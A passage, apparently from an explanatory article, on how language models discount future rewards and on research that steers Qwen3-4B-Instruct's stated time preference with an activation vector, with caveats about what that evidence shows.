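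Even a stable discount rate for GPT-5.4 would describe only how it answers questions about money. Evidence about the γ used in its training has to come from the training code or from tasks where waiting uses up the model's tokens or turns. In the guessing game, for instance, the training γ affected the number of guesses.

### Steering the preference

Researchers can also change a model's stated preference without retraining it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish short-term from long-term answers using the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. At layer 26, the classifier was right 99.2 per cent of the time. They took the direction that separated the two kinds of answer and added it to the model's internal activity as a steering vector while the model produced text.

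Adding the steering vector at layer 22 multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and reversing it pushed answers towards the short term. In open-ended writing, the model moved from dealing with immediate problems to discussing strategy. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the classifier was most accurate. Stronger steering made the text worse.

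This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's choices, because changing it changed the choices. It is weaker evidence about discounting, because the score measured whether the model favoured long-term over short-term answers, and the vector may have made it favour the language of planning and strategy. To show a change in time preference, researchers would need to repeat the choices between dated amounts and check that steering changes the premium the model requires for each extra month of waiting. They would also need a model whose choices do not depend on which option comes first.
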